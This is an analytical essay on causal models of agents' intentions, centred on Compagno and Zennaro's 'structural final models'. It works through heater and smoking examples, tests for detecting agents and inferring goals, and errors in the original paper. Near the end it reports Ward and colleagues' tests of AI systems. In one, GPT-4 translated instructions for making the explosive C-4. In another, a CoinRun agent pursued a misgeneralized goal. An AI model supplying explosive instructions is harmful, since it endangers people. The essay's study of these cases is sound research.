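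| Goal-directedness | yes | The utility states what the person wants |
| Explaining data | yes | The best rule makes the heater depend on the weather |
| Discriminating intentions | yes, with experiments | People with different goals respond to different changes |
| No loops | yes | Loops can arise only when several decisions depend on each other |
| No time | yes, for the model | Testing how a rule responds usually takes repeated trials |

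Compagno and Zennaro's objections about causal grounding and loops are fair criticisms of a model that only adds an intention variable and an arrow from the temperature, but they do not apply here. Their objection that the agent becomes just another mechanism is also much weaker here, because the person's rule depends on how the heater works, while the physics of the room does not depend on the person's rule.

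A structural final model still handles some things more easily than this approach. Deriving a rule from a utility requires assuming that the person chooses more or less rationally, whereas Compagno and Zennaro also allow rules that are biased or far from optimal. An influence diagram also needs a separate node for any information the person acts on. The person turns on the heater if the room would *otherwise* be cold, so a thermometer reading taken before anyone touches the switch can serve as that node. Someone who acts on a weather forecast has no such reading and has to work out how warm the room would be with the heater off.

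## Comparing the world with and without the agent

Once the heater is running, a thermometer cannot measure how warm the room would be without it. In a March 2026 preprint, Compagno and Zennaro represent that temperature as a separate variable. Their model contains two versions of the room, one without the agent and one with it, and the agent's action in the second version depends on the temperature in the first.

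### From a reversed arrow to two temperatures

Compagno's first attempt used only one room. *Final models* adds the electricity bill to the example, which is high when the heater runs. To say that someone heats the room for the sake of its temperature, it replaces H with an action, do(H), and reverses the arrow between the two, so that it runs from T to do(H). A goal then shows up in the data as missing rows, because the agent prevents some combinations that the physics allows:

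| Weather | Heater | Temperature | Bill | Goal: T = 1 | Goal: T < 2 | Goal: T > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | off | 0 | low | never | possible | never |
| mild | off | 1 | low | possible | possible | possible |
| bad | on | 1 | high | possible | possible | possible |
| mild | on | 2 | high | never | never | possible |

*Final models* claims that all three goals make the weather and the heater dependent, but this is true only of the goal T = 1. Someone who only wants to avoid a cold room can leave the heater on all year, and someone who only wants to avoid an overheated room can leave it off. In both cases the heater is independent of the weather. A goal rules out some behaviour but doesn't determine what the agent does within those limits.

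With the arrow reversed, the graph also no longer shows that the heater warms the room, even though the equation for T still uses H. Drawing both arrows would bring back the loop.

Two 2024 papers by Compagno add labels to the variables without changing the arrows. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* gives the example of a ball thrown at some pins, with the throw labeled "do" and the fall of the pins labeled "intend". *A Counterfactual View of Intention* replaces "intend" with "want" and applies the labels to a fireplace, where oxygen and wood cause fire, and fire causes heat and light. Labeling the fire "do" and the heat "want" expresses the hypothesis that people light fires for warmth. The hypothesis implies that they won't light one in a room that is already warm, even if it is dark.

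The labels don't change any equations, so the modeller cannot use a labelled model to calculate how often people light fires. That calculation requires a function that maps the state of the goal variable to an action. The second paper announces, in a footnote, a version based on twin graphs, which became the 2026 proposal.

### The intentional intervention

The modeller starts with an agentless model and chooses a policy variable X, a goal variable Y that is an effect of X, and a function f. The operation, which Compagno and Zennaro call an *intentional intervention*, then has two steps:

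1. Copy every endogenous variable together with its function. The original and the copy share the same random inputs.
2. In the copy, replace the function for the policy variable with X′ = f(Y), where Y is the goal variable in the *original*.

Their first step also fixes Y at a particular value, which causes a problem that is easier to see after an example. The result of the two steps is a *structural final model*. In the heated room, it consists of these equations:

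| Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|
| W = U_W | W′ = U_W |
| H = U_H | H′ = 1 if T < 0.5, and 0 otherwise |
| T = W + H + U_T | T′ = W′ + H′ + U_T |

The construction resembles the twin graph for counterfactuals, except that the researcher observes the copy instead of the original. The copy represents the actual world, in which the agent has acted. The original, which nobody observes, represents what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

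The new arrow runs from T to H′, so the action depends on a temperature it cannot affect. Compagno and Zennaro use this to prove that no loop can arise. A loop would have to lie within one world or pass through both. The original world is acyclic by assumption. The copy is acyclic too, because it has the same arrows except for those into X′ from other variables in the copy, which are removed. No loop can pass through both worlds, because arrows run from the original to the copy but not back, and nothing points into the random inputs they share.

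The proposal assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph and acts much faster than the random inputs change. Both worlds share their inputs because of this speed. In the heater example, the weather must not change between when the person works out how cold the room would be and when the heater has warmed it. The function f must be deterministic, but it need not be a good rule.

### Four cases in the heated room

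In Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, the four combinations of weather and heater are equally common in the world without the agent. Without the tiny noise term, they give:

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Temperature without the agent | Heater with the agent | Temperature with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | off | 0 | on | 1 |
| bad | on | 1 | off | 0 |
| mild | off | 1 | off | 1 |
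| mild | on | 2 | off | 1 |

The second row is odd. The heater would have been on and the room comfortable, so the agent concludes that the room doesn't need heating, switches the heater off, and ends up in the cold.

The room is therefore comfortable in three quarters of cases, compared with half without the agent. The weather and the heater become dependent, with a correlation of about −0.58, but in the researcher's table the correlation is −1 and the room is never cold. Four rows are too few to rule out this agent, who would produce four comfortable days in a row about 32 per cent of the time, but a hundred comfortable days would be enough.

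No other choice of f fixes this. A temperature of 1 without the agent can mean bad weather with the heater on or mild weather with the heater off. The person should have the heater on in the first case and off in the second, but a function of T has the same value in both. It is therefore wrong in half of these cases, and no rule of the form H′ = f(T) can keep this room comfortable in more than three quarters of all cases. The structural final model of the heated room therefore cannot reproduce the data that Compagno and Zennaro introduced it to explain.

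The simplest repair is to change the agentless model. If the heater stays off unless somebody turns it on, as it would in most empty houses, then U_H is always 0 and T equals W. The same rule now turns the heater on in bad weather and leaves it off in mild weather, which gives H′ = 1 − W′ and T′ = 1, as in the table. However, the heater no longer varies in the agentless model. A researcher who watched the empty house for years would never see the heater warm the room, and would have to learn its effect from an experiment or from the manual.

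Another repair keeps the coin flip but allows the agent to do nothing. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) shows how to write an intervention as an ordinary parent of the variable it acts on. The parent can take any value the variable can take, which overrides the variable's usual function, or the value "none", which leaves that function in place. The person can then turn the heater on if the temperature would be 0, turn it off if the temperature would be 2, and leave it alone if the temperature would be 1. The heater now stays on in the second row, and the room is comfortable in all four cases, again with H′ = 1 − W′.

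This is closer to von Wright's idea that an agent either makes something happen or lets it happen. In Compagno and Zennaro's definition, the agent always sets the policy variable, so "off" covers both switching the heater off and not touching it. The repair extends their definition by making H′ depend on what the heater would have done as well as on the temperature.

### An action that turns into a constant

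Read literally, the first step of Compagno and Zennaro's definition copies the model and also conditions on the goal variable having one particular value, Y = y, which updates the probabilities of the random inputs. The second step sets X′ to f(y). Since y is a single value, f(y) is a constant, so the agent's rule becomes an ordinary intervention.

For the heated room, this gives three separate models instead of one:

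| Supposed temperature without the agent | Weather | Heater with the agent | Temperature with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bad | on | 1 |
| 1 | bad or mild, equally likely | off | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | mild | off | 1 |

Within each model the heater never changes, so it is independent of the weather. The dependence that is supposed to reveal the agent appears only after pooling the three models with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Assuming a value for T also makes the random inputs dependent. For instance, if T is 1, one coin must have landed heads and the other tails.

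Compagno and Zennaro's simulation instead draws 10,000 days from the original distribution, calculates T for each day and applies the rule to it. Their graphs also have an arrow from T to H′, which makes sense only if T can vary. The first step is therefore best read as copying the model without assuming anything about Y, and the following discussion uses that reading.

### Limit cases

Compagno and Zennaro show that three familiar operations, including the counterfactual, are special cases of the intentional intervention, and their proof for the counterfactual uses the supposition. For example, someone might ask how warm the room would have been with the heater off, when it was in fact on. To express this as an intentional intervention, the researcher makes the heater both the policy variable and the goal variable, which the definition permits because every variable counts as its own descendant.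 The first step is to suppose H = 1, as observed, and f then sets H′ to 0. The researcher must also go back to treating the original as the actual world. Without the supposition, the calculation leaves out the observation that the heater was on and reduces to the intervention do(H′ = 0). A modeller who drops the supposition so that the agent's action can vary must therefore add such observations in a separate step.

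An ordinary intervention, do(H = 1), is the case in which f is a constant and there is no goal variable. Compagno and Zennaro describe it as the act of an agent with no awareness and no goal. Strictly, their definition requires a goal variable, so they have to allow an empty one.

The third special case is the dynamic treatment, in which the agent reacts to an earlier time step. The model has two steps, and the only arrow between them is the one the treatment adds. The first step represents the world without the agent, and the second represents the world with the agent. Compagno and Zennaro say that the random inputs need not be the same in both steps. That seems wrong, since a structural final model gives both worlds the same inputs by construction. Suppose a heater is off by default and a new coin flip determines the weather at each step. Someone who reacts to the previous step keeps the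 room comfortable only half the time, while in the structural final model the room is always comfortable. The two models agree only if the inputs carry over from one step to the next.

### Removing the world without the agent

Nobody observes W, H and T, so it is worth asking what happens if the modeller removes them. Since T = U_W + U_H + U_T and W′ = U_W, the agent's rule can refer to the observed weather instead, and three equations remain:

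- W′ = U_W
- H′ = 1 if W′ + U_H + U_T < 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- T′ = W′ + H′ + U_T

This is an ordinary acyclic structural causal model, with arrows from weather to heater, from weather to temperature and from heater to temperature. The input U_T appears in the equations for both the heater and the temperature, so the graph also needs a double-headed arrow between them. The model gives the same probabilities for everything the researcher observes. If the heater is off by default, U_H disappears too, leaving the acyclic rule for the person that a modeller could have written without any twin.

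The same approach works for every structural final model. In an acyclic model, the goal variable is always a function of the random inputs, so the modeller can write the action as a function of them too. If the agent's choices involve chance, a private random input can account for it, as Ward and colleagues point out for decision models.

Compagno and Zennaro treat the arrow from the weather to the heater as a misdescription of the agent, but the arrow reappears when the modeller leaves out the imaginary room.

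The reduction loses the distinction between changes the agent knows about before acting and changes it doesn't. Suppose the weather turns mild after the person has switched the heater on. In the structural final model, one can represent this by setting only W′ to 1. The agent's action still depends on the old weather, and the room overheats. If the person knew about the change in advance, one sets both W and W′ to 1, and the heater stays off. The three equations above cover only the second case, because in them the heater always depends on W′. To cover the first, the modeller would have to replace W′ with U_W in the heater's equation, which turns the arrow from weather to heater into a hidden common cause. The equations would then fail in the second case.

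This is a convenience of having two worlds, but an ordinary model with separate variables for the expected and the actual weather does the same. A structural final model is also a structural causal model, with six endogenous variables and three random inputs, and Compagno and Zennaro define it as one. Their operator therefore cannot produce any distribution that structural causal models could not already produce. They state in their abstract that structural causal models can be used to answer questions about an agent's intentions. They find faults in earlier ways of representing agents with such models, but do not claim that the models are unable to represent them.

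### What the second world adds

The advantage of the construction is that the modeller writes the equations for the room once, in the agentless model, and the copy inherits them. Suppose the heater is off by default and the owner seals the windows so well that the room is warm in any weather. When the modeller changes the temperature equation in the agentless model, the agent's behaviour changes too, because T is now always at least 1 and the rule leaves the heater off. In the reduced model, the modeller has to correct the heater's equation by hand.

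This works only for changes in what would happen without the action. If the owner replaces the heater with a cooler, the room without the agent is still as cold in bad weather, so f still gives "on". With mechanism nodes, the rule would change. A structural final model represents what the agent expects to happen if it does nothing, but not what it expects its action to do.

The construction also states the agent's reason for acting. A person who heats for comfort and a person who heats to dry the laundry have different structural final models, even if their records are identical. In the first model, the arrow into the action comes from the temperature in the world without the agent, and in the second it comes from the laundry. If the laundry would dry anyway, the second person's rule is to leave the heating off, while the first person's rule doesn't change.

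This is a better answer than a label because the modeller can calculate with it. But it identifies the variable the agent responds to, not the value the agent wants. "Turn the heater on if T < 0.5" looks like the rule of someone who wants to be warm only because we know that the heater warms the room. If the rule turned on the cooler instead, it would suit someone who likes extreme cold.

In Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, the agent smokes if the pleasure would be *above* 1 in the world without the agent, so it smokes most readily when the pleasure would come anyway. By Anscombe's standard, that makes smoking for pleasure pointless, and one would expect someone who was after pleasure to smoke when there would otherwise be too little of it. The definition allows this rule because it puts no restriction on f. Compagno and Zennaro list maximising the probability of some desired state as a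 requirement for an agent, but they don't build it into the operator.

The construction also cannot represent a goal if the agent would act the same way whatever the goal variable would have been. Someone who cares only about a low electricity bill will never turn the heater on. The bill is the goal variable, but f gives 0 whatever the bill would have been, so H′ does not depend on the bill and gets no arrow from it. The model is then the same as for the ordinary intervention do(H = 0), which has no goal on Compagno and Zennaro's account.

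### Agents who are wrong about the world

The assumption that the agent knows the causal graph is weaker than what the model needs. The graph W → T ← H is the same for a heater and a cooler, and it doesn't show whether today's weather is bad. To follow the rule, the person has to know the value of T, which also requires knowing the equations and the current state of the random inputs. Compagno and Zennaro seem to have something like this in mind, since they mention an agent who misjudges what would happen and turns on the heater unnecessarily, and they exclude this case by assumption.

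Simple misjudgements are easy to include. If the heater is off by default and the person relies on a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, in both bad and mild weather, the rule becomes H′ = f(E), where E is the temperature the person expects without heating. The room is then comfortable 90 per cent of the time.

This small change supports the causalist's reply that an earlier state of the person causes the action. If the person heats the room, the unheated room that T describes never exists, so T cannot cause the heating. The person's estimate E causes it. If the person never makes mistakes, E always equals T, and the model can leave E out. A causalist who reads the model this way could accept all of it.

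Agents who are wrong about what causes what are harder to include. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents who spread their belief over several causal models, choose the intervention that seems best, and learn from what they observe. One example is the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, some escaped, and there were soon more snakes than before. The governor's understanding of the situation could not account for this, so he had to revise it. The other example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing the sun would not rise otherwise. Because the tribe has never missed a day, every morning seems to confirm the belief.

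Belief changes in proportion to how well each causal model predicted the observation. If μ(M) is the agent's belief in model M before an observation and π(M, o) is the probability that M gives to the observation o, the new belief is

μ(M) × π(M, o) / (sum of the same product over all models considered).

When every model the agent believes in gives the observation a probability of zero, the formula fails because the sum is zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a set of fallback beliefs for such cases, including the governor's.

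Heating the house can also become a ritual. Suppose the occupant is 90 per cent sure that the pipes will freeze on any night without heating, although the house stands in a valley where they never would. Heating costs 1 a night and frozen pipes would cost 100, so a night without heating has an expected cost of 90, and the occupant heats every night. The pipes are intact each morning, which was certain under both hypotheses, so the occupant's confidence stays at 90 per cent. A single night without heating would reduce it to zero. An occupant who planned far enough ahead might risk that night for a 10 per cent chance of never having to pay for heating again, but the expected savings would take about 900 nights to cover the expected damage. Halpern and colleagues call a situation a *steady state* if an agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces only observations that those beliefs can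 explain. Such an agent has no reason to change either its beliefs or its behaviour.

Compagno and Zennaro's definition excludes this occupant because it requires the goal variable to be an effect of the policy variable, and in this valley heating does not affect the state of the pipes. It excludes the ritual before sunrise for the same reason. A researcher who knew the valley and assumed the occupant did too would have to look for another purpose, such as comfort.

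One way to include the occupant is to let the two worlds follow different equations. The world without the agent follows the occupant's beliefs, so the pipes freeze whenever the heater is off. The rule "heat if the pipes would otherwise freeze" then turns the heater on every night. The world with the agent follows the true equations, and the pipes stay intact. The graph still has no loop, but the world without the agent is now part of the description of the occupant, not a true causal model of the house that a researcher could test independently of the people in it. Compagno and Zennaro leave agents with wrong causal models to future work.

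A model can also represent beliefs as ordinary variables, without a second world. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this for simulated agents that walk to places on a map. An agent's preferences determine what kind of place it wants to visit. That choice and its beliefs about which places are closed determine its destination, which determines its route. An agent that wrongly believes the nearest café is closed will walk past it to another one. The graph has no loops, and the destination is a prior cause of the walk, which is the treatment of goals that Compagno and Zennaro reject. The program learned to infer preferences and beliefs from routes by training on simulated agents whose mental states were known, and the paper does not claim that it could have learned this from routes alone.

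## Testing data for an agent and for its goal

A researcher with a table of weather, temperature and heater settings may want to know whether somebody has been operating the heater and, if so, what for. Compagno and Zennaro propose a procedure for each question. To detect an agent, the researcher compares the data with a causal model of the system that contains no agent. To find the agent's goal, the researcher assumes that an agent is acting, then interferes with the effects of its action.

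### Detecting an agent

The detection procedure has four steps:

1. Take a causal graph of the system without the agent, and make sure there are good reasons to trust it.
2. List the independences that the graph implies.
3. Test them in the data.
4. If one of them fails, conclude that somebody has been setting one of the variables.

In the heated room, the graph W → T ← H implies only one independence to test, between weather and heater. Compagno and Zennaro drew 10,000 days from the agentless model and applied the Fisher z-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. They counted a dependence as real if this probability was below 0.05, and they found none. They then added an agent who turns the heater on whenever the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and weather and heater became dependent.

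Their equations also determine how strong the dependence should be. The agent has the heater on only when the weather is bad and the heater would otherwise be off, which is a quarter of all days. Writing W′ and H′ for the weather and heater in the world with the agent:

- The average of W′ × H′ is 0, because the heater is never on in mild weather.
- The covariance is 0 − 1/2 × 1/4 = −1/8.
- The standard deviations are 1/2 for the weather and √3/4 for the heater.
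- The correlation is (−1/8) / (√3/8) = −1/√3, or about −0.58.

With 10,000 days, the test detects any correlation stronger than about 0.02 in either direction, so it would almost certainly detect this one. With 20 days, it would do so about four times out of five. The four days in the researcher's original table are too few. If three of them have bad weather and the heater is on for three, the mild day will be the one without heating a quarter of the time by chance alone.

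In the appendix, Compagno and Zennaro list the separations in the graph of the final model, and the list includes H′ and W′. This cannot be right. If the graph separated the two variables, the model with the agent would explain their dependence no better than the model without the agent. The paper's own proof that agents can be detected relies on a path that connects them. For the heated room, the path is

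H′ ← T ← W ← U_W → W′

The path between H′ and W′ through U_W contains two chains and a fork but no collider, so it is open as long as none of the variables along it is known. The appendix's mistake may come from leaving the random inputs out of the graph. Without U_W, the only path between H′ and W′ runs through the collider T′, and d-separation then gives exactly the appendix's three results. The mistake does not affect the construction, because its definition includes the shared inputs.

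### Other explanations for the dependence

An unexpected dependence is evidence of an agent only if the researcher has good reasons to reject other explanations, such as these:

| Explanation | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | An outdoor sensor switches the heater | Light a stove in bad weather and see whether the heater still comes on |
| Hidden common cause | The heater runs on a winter timer, and bad weather comes in winter | Compare days within the same season |
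| Selected records | Somebody deleted the uncomfortable days | Check that the log covers every day |
| Days that are not independent | Weather and heater both stay the same for weeks | Use days that are far apart |

The last explanation is easy to overlook. Suppose that the weather and the heater each change on one day in twenty, independently of each other. Long spells of bad weather and long spells of heating will sometimes overlap by chance. As a result, 10,000 such days give only about as much information about the correlation as 1,050 independent days. A researcher who treated the days as independent would find a "significant" dependence about half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

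An outdoor sensor and a person both produce H = 1 − W, so a researcher who thought a sensor was twice as likely as a person before seeing the table should still think so after seeing a thousand rows.

Records from when the house was empty would be more useful, because the researcher could compare Pr(W), Pr(H | W) and Pr(T | W, H) before and after people moved in. If only Pr(H | W) has changed, the weather and the physics of the room have not changed, and something new is setting the heater. An arrow that was missing from the graph all along could not explain this change, but a sensor that somebody installed when people moved in could.

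The comparison also would not show that whatever sets the heater has a purpose, because a new thermostat would make the heater depend on the weather too. In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno accepts that his models cannot establish whether an event is an action, and that one could use them to describe the room temperature as the intended effect of a thermostat. *Final models* likewise says that the method can identify the ends of an action but cannot answer the question "Is this an action?" The later claim to detect agents goes further than this. The procedure detects a departure from the agentless model, and the researcher needs other grounds for attributing that departure to an agent.

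### Agents who leave no trace

Compagno and Zennaro suggest that the procedure might be sound but incomplete. If so, a broken independence is enough to show that an agent is present, but an agent may also be present when every independence holds. They describe three kinds of agent that the procedure would miss.

An agent might set the heater at random, perhaps to avoid detection. The weather and the heater then remain independent, although the heater may run more or less often than before. The researcher can notice that change only by knowing how often the heater ran without the agent, which the graph doesn't show. If the heater runs with probability one half in the agentless model and the agent sets it by flipping a fair coin, the frequency doesn't change either.

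An agent might also do exactly what would have happened anyway. Philosophers discuss the example of someone who lowers an arm at the speed at which it would have fallen. The movement is an action, but any record of the arm's position would be the same if the arm had fallen. Finally, an agent might hold a variable at a value where it would have stayed anyway.

In the heated room there are further exceptions, which Compagno and Zennaro do not mention. They claim that an agent who sets one of the causes of a simple collider will break an independence, and their proof shows that a path is open. But an open path only allows a dependence and does not guarantee one. Let f(T) be 1 if the agent has the heater on at a given temperature without the agent, and 0 otherwise. In bad weather that temperature is 0 or 1, and in mild weather it is 1 or 2, with equal chances in each case. The heater is therefore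 on with probability

- (f(0) + f(1)) / 2 in bad weather
- (f(1) + f(2)) / 2 in mild weather

These are equal whenever f(0) = f(2), which holds for four of the eight possible rules. Two of the four keep the heater always on or always off. The other two respond to the temperature. One has the heater on when the temperature would be 0 or 2, and the other only when it would be 1. These would be unusual ways to heat a room, but the definition of an intentional intervention allows any rule. For these two rules, the equality holds only if the coin is fair. If the heater would otherwise be on 60 per cent of the time, an agent following the first of them has it on 40 per cent of the time in bad weather and 60 per cent in mild weather, so the heater again depends on the weather.

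The choice of statistical test can also hide an agent. The Fisher z-test checks for linear correlation. Suppose cold, mild and hot weather are equally common, and somebody runs an air conditioner that can heat and cool only when the weather is cold or hot. Whether it is running depends entirely on the weather, but the correlation is zero because the two extremes cancel out. A test that compared how often the air conditioner runs in each kind of weather would find the dependence.

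### Interfering with one effect at a time

The smoker goes undetected for another reason, which is that choosing to smoke for pleasure breaks none of the independences in the graph P ← S → D. To find the goal, the researcher has to prevent one effect of the action and observe whether people still perform it, a method Compagno calls *interference*. For example, to test whether people practise a sport in order to win medals, the researcher would stop them from winning medals and observe how much they practise, whereas in a causal experiment the researcher would stop them from practising and count the medals.

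To test the hypothesis that people practise sport to get fit, and not to lose weight, live longer or win medals, Compagno proposes three interferences:

- Forbid people to enter competitions. If they practise as much as before, they were not doing it for the medals.
- Make people smoke, which shortens their lives. If they practise as much as before, they were not doing it to live longer.
- Put people on a diet without protein, so that they still lose weight but do not get fit. If they practise as much as before, fitness was not the goal, and neither was a longer life.

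The diet replaces an interference with weight loss. Preventing weight loss would also prevent fitness, so people might quit whichever of the two they wanted. Compagno says that if people quit on the diet, this proves that they wanted to be fit. But the diet also removes the longer life that comes from fitness, so quitting fits that goal equally well. The researcher needs the results together:

| Goal | No medals | No fitness | No longer life |
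|---|---|---|---|
| Lose weight | continue | continue | continue |
| Get fit | continue | quit | continue |
| Live longer | continue | quit | quit |
| Win medals | quit | continue | continue |

Each goal produces its own pattern of continuing and quitting, so three interferences are enough to distinguish four goals if everyone has exactly one of them. Someone for whom either medals or fitness would be reason enough continues when the researcher blocks only one and quits when the researcher blocks both. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that testing all combinations of effects becomes impractical in larger models. Two effects give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

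Compagno recommends a randomised experiment in which one group is not allowed to compete. The experiment measures an average over the group, so if the share of people who practise falls from 60 to 40 per cent, a third of those who would have practised needed the prospect of medals. He also considers using ordinary records of people who compete and people who do not, adjusted for common causes such as age. This is riskier because people choose whether to compete. Those who practise without ever competing probably care least about medals, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how the others would behave.

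### The simulated smoker

Compagno and Zennaro apply the same method to their simulated agent. It smokes if the pleasure without the agent, P = 0.5S + 1 + U_P, would be above 1, which means that 0.5S + U_P is above 0. This happens 50 per cent of the time when the coin flip S is 0 and 69.1 per cent of the time when S is 1, so the agent smokes in about 59.6 per cent of cases.

They then intervene on each effect before the agent acts. Fixing the damage at 0 does not change how often the agent smokes. When they fix the pleasure at 0, the agent never smokes, because 0 is not above 1. They conclude that the agent's intention depends on pleasure and not on damage.

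This conclusion is correct in that the agent's rule includes pleasure but not damage. But it doesn't show that the agent smokes *to get* pleasure, because the rule depends on how much pleasure there would be without the agent, not on how much smoking adds. The table compares this agent with the earlier smoker, who weighs added pleasure (10 per unit) against added damage (−10 per unit). Both agents know about each change before they decide.

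| Change | Simulated agent smokes | Smoker who wants the added pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | always |
| Damage fixed at 0 | 59.6% | always |
| Pleasure fixed at 0 | never | never |
| Pleasure fixed at 2 | always | never |
| Smoking adds nothing to pleasure | 50% | never |
| Smoking lowers pleasure by 0.5 | 40.4% | never |

Compagno and Zennaro do not try the last three changes, but the figures for their agent follow from their equations. If pleasure is 2 whether or not anyone smokes, smoking cannot increase it, yet their agent always smokes. When smoking makes the agent less happy, the agent still smokes in two cases out of five. In Compagno's fireplace example, people who want warmth don't light a fire in a warm room. By the same test, this agent is not smoking for pleasure.

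The agent smokes less often when smoking stops adding to pleasure, 50 per cent of the time instead of 59.6, but only because people smoke in the agentless model. A coin flip makes them smoke half the time in that model, and the pleasure from that smoking raises P. If nobody smoked in the agentless model, P would be 1 + U_P, and the agent would smoke half the time whether or not cigarettes gave any pleasure.

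### Cutting the link between act and effect

The experiment with pleasure fixed at 0 is hard to interpret because it both lowers pleasure and prevents smoking from affecting it. The simulated agent stops smoking because pleasure is lower, while the other smoker stops because smoking no longer affects pleasure.

The same problem affects one of the interferences in the sport example, making people smoke. Banning competitions stops practice from winning medals, and the diet stops it from making people fit. Smoking shortens people's lives, but sport may still prolong them. Suppose that sport extends life from 80 to 83 years for non-smokers and from 70 to 73 for smokers. Someone who practises to live longer then has as much reason to continue after being made to smoke as before, so the test would wrongly exclude this goal.

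A better experiment cuts the link from the act to the effect and varies the level separately. For smoking, the researcher could assign people at random to three groups:

- The first group gets ordinary cigarettes.
- The second group gets cigarettes that cost and harm as much but give no pleasure.
- The third group gets ordinary cigarettes and a patch that supplies all the pleasure of smoking, so that the cigarettes add nothing.

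The last two groups correspond to Anscombe's two ways of contradicting an intention. Someone who smokes for the pleasure should quit in both the second group, where pleasure is low even with smoking, and the third, where it is high even without smoking. If nobody smokes without the agent, the simulated agent would instead smoke as often in the second group as in the first (50 per cent of cases) and more often in the third (69 per cent).

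Compagno mentions a suitable experiment. He says that people will not turn on a stove if somebody has insulated the pot from it. The same method would also help distinguish a person from a thermostat in the heated room. If an engineer vents the heater's warm air outdoors, an ordinary thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, but a person who knows about the vent has no reason to do so.

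### What the experiment requires

The people in the experiment must know and believe that the link is gone, just as the agents in Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure must be able to learn that a mechanism has changed.

The act must also require some money or effort. If heating is free and takes no effort, the occupant has no reason to turn off a heater that no longer warms the room. The researcher would see no change and might conclude that warmth was never the goal. A charge for electricity would solve this, as long as it is less than a warm room is worth to the occupant.

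Finally, the interference should change nothing else that matters to the agent. Ward and colleagues' tests of the language model GPT-4 include an example of how this can go wrong. They added a statement to a message that an outcome was already assured and checked whether the answer changed. In one test, which gave a plausible result, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4's answer was to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, the answer changed to taking aspirin, unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues infer that getting an ambulance to the user was an intended outcome of the first answer.

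The same method gave an absurd result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The more likely explanation is that the added sentence, which was supposed to guarantee that the user had this knowledge, also drew attention to what the text was about. A naive reading would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives and stopped once this was unnecessary.

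Tests on a video game avoid this problem because the researcher can change the game directly. In CoinRun, a program is supposed to collect a coin, which is always at the far right of the level in the standard version. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on this version that still heads for the right-hand end when the coin is directly in front of it. They conclude that the coin was not an intended outcome, because guaranteeing it does not change the program's route. A program trained with coins in many places does change its route. They add that a complete test would have to guarantee every relevant combination of outcomes, which is not feasible. The result therefore shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

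### Comparing observed effects with known ones

Compagno and Zennaro leave discovering goals from observational data to future work. Their smoking model suggests a way to do this if experiments have already shown how strongly smoking affects pleasure and damage.

The simulated agent tends to smoke when U_P is high, so U_P averages 0.63 when the agent smokes and −0.93 when it does not. Pleasure is higher with smoking both because smoking adds 0.5 and because the agent smokes on occasions that would have been pleasant anyway. The observed difference in pleasure is 0.5 + 0.63 + 0.93, or about 2.06. The observed difference in damage is 0.3, exactly what smoking adds, because the agent's choice does not depend on U_D.

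A researcher who knew the true effects would therefore see that the data exaggerate the effect on pleasure but not the effect on damage. This is evidence, obtained without any interference, that the agent responds to pleasure. The direction of the error is also evidence about the agent's rule. For example, someone who smokes to cheer up might smoke whenever pleasure would be *below* 1. The observed difference would then be −1.06, as if smoking made people unhappy.

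An unmeasured common cause could produce the same mismatch. If people smoke more at parties, and parties are pleasant anyway, smoking and pleasure will be more strongly related than the effect of smoking alone can explain. The comparison also detects only agents who respond to the level of the goal variable. Suppose instead that people smoke if they value the pleasure it adds enough to accept the damage. If how much they value it is unrelated to U_P, the observed difference in pleasure is the true effect, 0.5, and the comparison does not show why they smoke.
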